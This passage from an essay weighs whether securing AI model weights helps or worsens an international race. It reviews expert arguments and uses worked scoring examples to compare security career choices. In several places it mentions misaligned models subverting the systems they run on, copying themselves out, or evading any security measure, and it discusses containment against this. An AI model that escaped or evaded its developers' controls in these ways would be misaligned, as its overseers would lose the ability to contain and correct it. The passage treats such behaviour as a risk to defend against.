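Most of these replies assume that it is good for the leader to stay ahead, which Habryka doubts. A country will prepare for the worst if it suspects that its rival has a decisive model and it has no way to check. Habryka compared this to nuclear weapons. Suppose two sides are equally strong, but each sees a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. Both build more, and each builds more again when it notices the other doing so. They would have less reason to build more if they could see or take each other's models. Habryka guessed that the best outcome is for the major nations all to have access to competing models.

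A rival might be able to check how capable a developer's model is through ordinary customer access, without getting the weights. But it is hard to prove that this model is the developer's strongest and that the developer has not weakened it for the check.

A related objection is that better security gives both sides more reason to race. If the loser can soon steal the winner's model, the winner's lead is short. Better security makes the lead last longer, which makes winning more valuable and losing worse.

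A commenter who writes as tlevin answered Habryka with a worked scenario:

1. Country X has a model that automates 90% of AI research. At full speed, X needs four months to build a better one and four more to build one that is close to superintelligent, or eight months in all.
2. Country Y has a fifth of X's chips. If Y has X's weights, each step should take it about 20 months, but X cannot be sure of that. X's estimate for Y ranges from 5 to 80 months.
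3. If Y does not have the weights, it first has to build a comparable model itself. That would probably take 18 months, and at least 12 on a cautious estimate.

Under the cautious estimates, X can count on only 5 months if Y has the weights, which is less than the 8 months it needs at full speed. If the weights are secure, X can count on 12 + 5 = 17 months. It could then use more than half of its computing power for safety and would have an extra year to negotiate with Y.

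The 5 months are a low estimate for a single step, and Y has two steps to take, so both totals may be too low. This does not affect the 12-month difference between them, which is a cautious estimate of Y's follower lag, the shortest time in which Y might catch up without stealing anything. Measured lags are much shorter. With Epoch's average of four months, X could count on 9 months, barely more than it needs. Adding three months of internal use before release brings the total to 12. Y might take longer to match a model it cannot query and so cannot distill, but at 2026 lags security gives X a few extra months, not a year.

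tlevin also attached conditions. X has to use the time well, which tlevin thought more likely if the world knew almost immediately what X had built. A country working in secret might use its lead to seize power instead. And someone who worries more about AI-assisted coups than about misaligned AI might prefer several competing projects to one with a secure lead.

Greenblatt replied to Habryka that the main question is when strong security arrives. Suppose a company builds a model that makes AI research ten times faster, and China immediately steals it because the company's security is weak. The US government then secures the company. Its later models are safe from theft, but China's research is now much faster, so the United States races to stay ahead. If the company had been secured earlier, the United States would have had a longer lead and a stronger position in negotiations.

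Habryka thought it more likely that states would keep stealing, because protecting weights from them would be an unprecedented achievement in computer security. If Habryka is right, early security work does little to speed up or slow the race. But if strong security does eventually arrive, Greenblatt's sequence is a serious problem for Habryka's view. In that sequence, one early theft speeds up the rival, and the lockdown that follows prevents both sides from checking on each other.

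Greenblatt doubted that a company with weak security would have to pause to improve it, though some might hope so. He would rather save any pause for later, when the company already has models powerful enough to transform society.

Neither side has much evidence about how governments would behave. Security clearly helps in tlevin's scenario if the leader uses its extra months to slow down. Anthropic, for example, has promised to delay its most dangerous work, but only while it has a clear lead, so a longer lead could make it more likely to pause. If the leader would race at full speed anyway, the extra months mostly raise the stakes, and Habryka's worry is stronger.

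### If the methods escape anyway

All of this assumes that a rival without the weights has to catch up at its own pace. A rival that has stolen the leader's algorithmic insights can catch up faster. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

The value of such a theft is limited. By the same estimate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need methods about 27 months better than its own to make up the difference (a tenfold gap is 3.3 halvings of the computing needed, at eight months each). A rival with nearly as many chips as the leader would need much less help, and secure weights might delay it by little more than the months a training run takes. Some insights also lose their value within weeks because others discover them independently.

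Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated stealing insights through human sources as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. At the top level of protection, researchers working on the most sensitive insights could not belong to more than one compartment or work remotely. They would face travel restrictions and might live on site. These rules would restrict the exchange of ideas far more than protecting weights does, which is part of why Brundage would secure weights first.

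Under RAND's framework, a company can choose SL4 for weights and only SL2 for insights. That combination makes most sense when the likely thief is short of chips, because it could run a stolen model but would struggle to train its own. Against a state with plenty of chips, the combination mainly protects the months when the leader has a finished model and the rival is still training one. Those months matter most if the model can already speed up AI research.

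## What the dispute means for choosing a security career

Someone can choose a security job sensibly without settling the dispute over weight security, because some jobs depend on the answer much more than others. Designing an SL5 facility is worthwhile only if SL5 is achievable and the lead it protects matters, while keeping intruders from tampering with a training run is worthwhile even if neither is true.

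### The case for going into security

Ladish and Heim, in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term* (2022), argued that states would increasingly target AI developers and that the thieves would probably be less careful with powerful AI than the developers they stole from. They thought better security would also ease the competitive pressure on careful developers. They conceded that most attempts to protect such complex systems had failed, even when the stakes were high, but thought an extraordinary effort was still worthwhile. A commenter objected that very little AI capabilities research spreads through espionage. This objection is fair for algorithmic insights but weaker for weights, because rivals can't get those from a paper or a new hire.

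Ladish was more optimistic in his 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He called security one of the most tractable problems in AI safety because engineers can mostly apply known methods. Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-timers to a few dozen people in two years. But he guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, which he did not expect companies to spend voluntarily. He therefore wanted companies to work with governments, which have the best attackers to test defenses and more experience screening staff. Most of the best defenders work at technology companies. His argument supports careers in government as well as engineering.

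The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours has recommended this work for years. Its current review, 80,000 Hours' *AI security*, postdates June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 for a time. The review covers three kinds of work:

- protecting AI from outside attackers
- stopping misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from subverting the systems they run on
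- verifying that companies and countries keep to rules about AI

The review recommends the field mainly to people who already have security experience. It also warns that AI changes quickly, that colleagues may know little about security, and that what someone builds may get little use.

In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving, a foundation that funds projects in this field, estimated that about 120 people had significantly advanced five neglected problems, including weight security and the safe use of untrusted AI models. She estimated that their work was equivalent to 40 to 60 full-time jobs, and that 150 to 200 people were working on securing critical infrastructure. She called her investigation relatively shallow. One more person can matter a lot in a field this small, but a field can also be small because its problems are too hard.

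### Why Karnofsky changed his emphasis

Holden Karnofsky used to be a prominent advocate of weight security. 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI*, published in March 2025, includes his argument that the future of humanity could depend on information security. In February 2026, he wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that weight security is still extremely important, but not obviously the top security priority.

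He had explained part of his reasoning in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He distinguished confidentiality, keeping attackers from getting secrets such as weights, from integrity, keeping them from tampering with a system. Tampering could mean breaking a model or training it to serve someone other than its owner.

Karnofsky imagined ten companies with similar models. If three prevent theft, a state will steal from one of the other seven, so the world gains almost nothing until all ten are secure. But if an attacker sabotages seven companies, the world still has three reliable sources of AI, and each additional company that resists sabotage adds another.

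The argument about theft works only if the ten models are similar. If one company has an unreleased model that is months ahead, a thief cannot get it anywhere else, so securing that company alone helps. The argument about sabotage is also somewhat oversimplified, because seven sabotaged models could do great damage while the other three stay reliable. Still, Karnofsky gives a good reason to think that one person's work against sabotage can help even if not every competitor does the same.

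His other reason came from watching Anthropic try to meet its own security standard. The company concentrated on a few measures, especially caps on outgoing data. Karnofsky considers the caps a fairly good bet, but worries that the company neglected the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against many kinds of attack. He also now better understands how hard it is to keep weights from the strongest attackers.

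Karnofsky says he is not a security expert. He is married to Anthropic's president, so he has a large financial stake in Anthropic, for which top-level weight security would be very expensive. But the company's 2026 security push included basic measures such as cutting standing access, which suggests that it had indeed left ordinary security work undone.

### Which jobs depend on which answers

The table sorts seven kinds of job by how they would fare if the sceptics turned out to be right on each point.

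| Job | If nobody can reach SL5 | If open weights stay a few months behind | If algorithmic insights leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| General security at a lab | Still stops criminals and many state operations | Still protects unreleased models and customer data | Keeps most of its value |
| Insider-risk work | Still stops many thieves and saboteurs | Matters less for released models | Loses value for secrets already out |
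| Confidential computing and chip security | Still useful at lower levels and for verification | Matters mainly for unreleased models | Matters most against states short of chips |
| SL5 standards and facilities | Loses most of its value | Matters mainly for unreleased models | Matters most against states short of chips |
| Protection against sabotage | Keeps much of its value | Keeps its value | Keeps its value |
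| Containment of misaligned models | Keeps much of its value | Keeps its value inside the lab | Keeps its value |
| Government policy | Turns toward deterrence and treaties | Turns toward open-weight models | Turns toward control of chips |

Working on protection against sabotage or containment of misaligned models is the safest choice for someone unsure about weight security. These areas overlap with each other and with weight security. For example, a cap on outgoing data slows both a spy stealing the weights and a model trying to copy itself out. But containment depends on a different assumption, that the models are too weak to escape. Chaver acknowledges the objection that a superintelligent AI could evade any security measure, in which case only work on the model's goals would help.

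Chip security is a less risky career choice than it looks, because the same skills are useful for verification. If the United States and China agreed to stop training more powerful models, each would need to check that the other's data centers were only running existing ones. Tom Milton, who runs the British hardware lab Amodo Design, estimates that only about 50 engineers worldwide work on this, according to an interview summary on 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* page. His lab has a pilot system that reruns a cluster's work on a separate machine and checks that the agreed model accounts for all the cluster's network traffic. Someone who shares Oliver Habryka's worry that secrecy will speed up a race should find this work more attractive than building SL5 facilities.

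Policy work can also make the engineering more valuable. After the congressional elections of November 2026, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours listed measures that were already popular in both parties, including a requirement that companies secure their weights. Such a law would partly address Karnofsky's objection about the ten companies, because it would apply to every American developer.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 specialists and leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should do. The group ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI first in importance, confidential computing fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. The top three for cost-effectiveness were a shared library of security resources, specifications for top-tier tests by simulated attackers, and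 incident response plans. Neither confidential computing nor the hardware module was in the top six for cost-effectiveness.

The difference matters to someone choosing a job, because a modest project that one person can finish may achieve more than a small part in an important one. But the rankings reflect the opinions of a small group. Some of the people who wrote the report also work for Irregular, a company that sells simulated attacks and security audits, and they disclose that they could profit from several of the recommendations.

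### A worked comparison

Suppose an experienced engineer has two offers, one to help build SL5 facilities and the other to protect a lab's training runs from sabotage. The engineer can score each job by multiplying three numbers:

1. the chance that the protection can be ready in time
2. the chance that it matters if it is
3. the engineer's contribution if both hold, meaning how much more the engineer would achieve than whoever the employer would otherwise hire

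All the figures below are illustrative, and the points for contribution are an arbitrary unit.

| Who is judging which job | Ready in time | Matters | Contribution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supporter, on the SL5 job | 50% | 60% | 10 | 3.0 |
| A sceptic, on the SL5 job | 10% | 20% | 10 | 0.2 |
| Either, on the sabotage job | 80% | 50% | 4 | 1.6 |

The SL5 job has the higher contribution figure because few people do that work. The supporter should take it, since it scores 3.0 against 1.6 for the sabotage job. On the sceptic's figures the sabotage job scores eight times as high as the SL5 job, so the sceptic should take that one. They disagree only about how likely SL5 is to be ready in time and how likely a protected lead is to matter. The SL5 job scores higher whenever the product of those two probabilities is more than 16%. If the engineer thinks a protected lead has a 60% chance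 of mattering, the SL5 job is the better choice when SL5 has at least a 27% chance of being ready in time.

This calculation undervalues the SL5 job because it treats SL5 as all or nothing. Suppose the same work also produces tools that help ordinary labs, worth 1 point whether or not anyone reaches SL5. The sceptic's score for the job then rises from 0.2 to 1.2, and most of it comes from those tools. For a sceptic considering an SL5 job, the main question is therefore whether anyone would use its results at SL3 or SL4.

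### Hiring, training and automation

How much someone contributes by taking a security job depends heavily on who else would take it. 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* says that around 2023, AI labs and other organizations often told the nonprofit that security roles were important but hard to fill. Its current review still describes a shortage, worst in infrastructure security, verification and hardware, and among people who know both security and machine learning. But 80,000 Hours exists partly to steer people into such jobs, and general security staff may be easier to replace than these specialists. Anthropic, for example, moved some of its product engineers into security work in 2026.

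A staff shortage may also reflect a company's priorities more than a lack of candidates. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that when Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, its security team said it needed more people to comply, and then got them. A candidate can ask the employer how long the post has been open and how strong the next-best applicant is. In the worked example, a strong runner-up for the sabotage job might cut the engineer's contribution from 4 points to 1 and the job's score from 1.6 to 0.4. The sceptic would still prefer the sabotage job to the SL5 job at its original score of 0.2, but not at the 1.2 it scores when by-products are included.

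Training time rules out some options for beginners. At the end of 2026, the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 is one to three years away. An experienced security engineer can learn the necessary AI fairly quickly. One course listed on the effective altruism *Opportunities Board* teaches experienced professionals about securing frontier AI in seven days. Learning security from scratch takes much longer. If a beginner needs two years of training and the work has to be finished in three, they have one year left to contribute, and the supporter's score for the SL5 job drops from 3.0 to 1.0. Beginners lose less by training for jobs that will still matter after 2029.

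The deadline could also come sooner. Wiblin wrote in 2026 that many technical staff at AI companies, including Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, thought companies might be able to hand AI research over entirely to AI as early as 2027. 80,000 Hours recommends that beginners quickly become expert in one narrow area, such as a particular method of hardware verification, or join a research fellowship.

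AI is also changing security work. In their first month with Anthropic's Mythos model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs than in the previous year. In *Anthropic's Mythos AI and the Future of Cybersecurity Careers* (2026), Duke University's careers office expects AI to automate much of the work of sorting reported flaws, reproducing attacks and reading logs, and expects more demand for people who can direct AI security tools and check their findings. The forecast is plausible, and it is worse for beginners than for experts, because junior staff often learn by doing the routine tasks that AI is taking over, while someone still has to decide whether a tool's findings are right and which risks to accept.

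### Whether securing a lab mainly helps it compete

A lab's security engineers protect its revenue and reputation as well as its weights. Wiblin has urged staff at AI companies to reconsider their roles. He thinks helping to make models more capable looks worse than it used to, and that their help is needed less and less for purely commercial work. A security engineer whose work mostly enables product launches has reason to take his argument seriously.

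On the broader objection, Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that if everyone who considers AI very dangerous stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because others would take over most of the investment and talent. If he is right, a security engineer who refuses to work at a lab does not slow AI down much. But working there may still do no good, so the engineer has to look at the particular job. For example, limiting what a lab's own models can access mainly makes them safer, while preventing outages mainly helps the business.

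People who do not want to help a single company can work on tools and rules for all of them. An advertisement on the *Opportunities Board* offered $140,000 to $200,000 for a researcher to draft SL5 standards. Chaver thinks too few organizations outside the labs turn policy proposals into working technology. Such work achieves little unless the labs adopt it, so people who have already worked at one may be best suited to it. Working outside the labs still carries risks because, as Chaver acknowledges, better security could concentrate power or give a rival a reason to strike first.

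### Common mistakes

Reaching SL4 is useful even if a lab never reaches SL5. OC5 operations are so rare that SL4 could still stop most of the state attacks the lab is likely to face.

Another mistake is to judge a job by its title. 80,000 Hours points out that many "AI security" positions are conventional cybersecurity done with AI tools. A candidate who wants to protect weights or prevent sabotage should ask which systems the team protects and whether the team can delay a launch. If it can't, even an excellent engineer may end up installing the inadequate substitutes that jbash described.

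People can also put too much weight on their first choice of problem. Chaver expects that someone with the right skills could move fairly easily from an intractable problem to another on her list, because the systems and techniques overlap. An experienced engineer can therefore reasonably spend a year finding out whether part of SL5 works. That is harder to justify for a beginner who has trained only for SL5, who would do better to learn skills that sabotage protection and verification also need.
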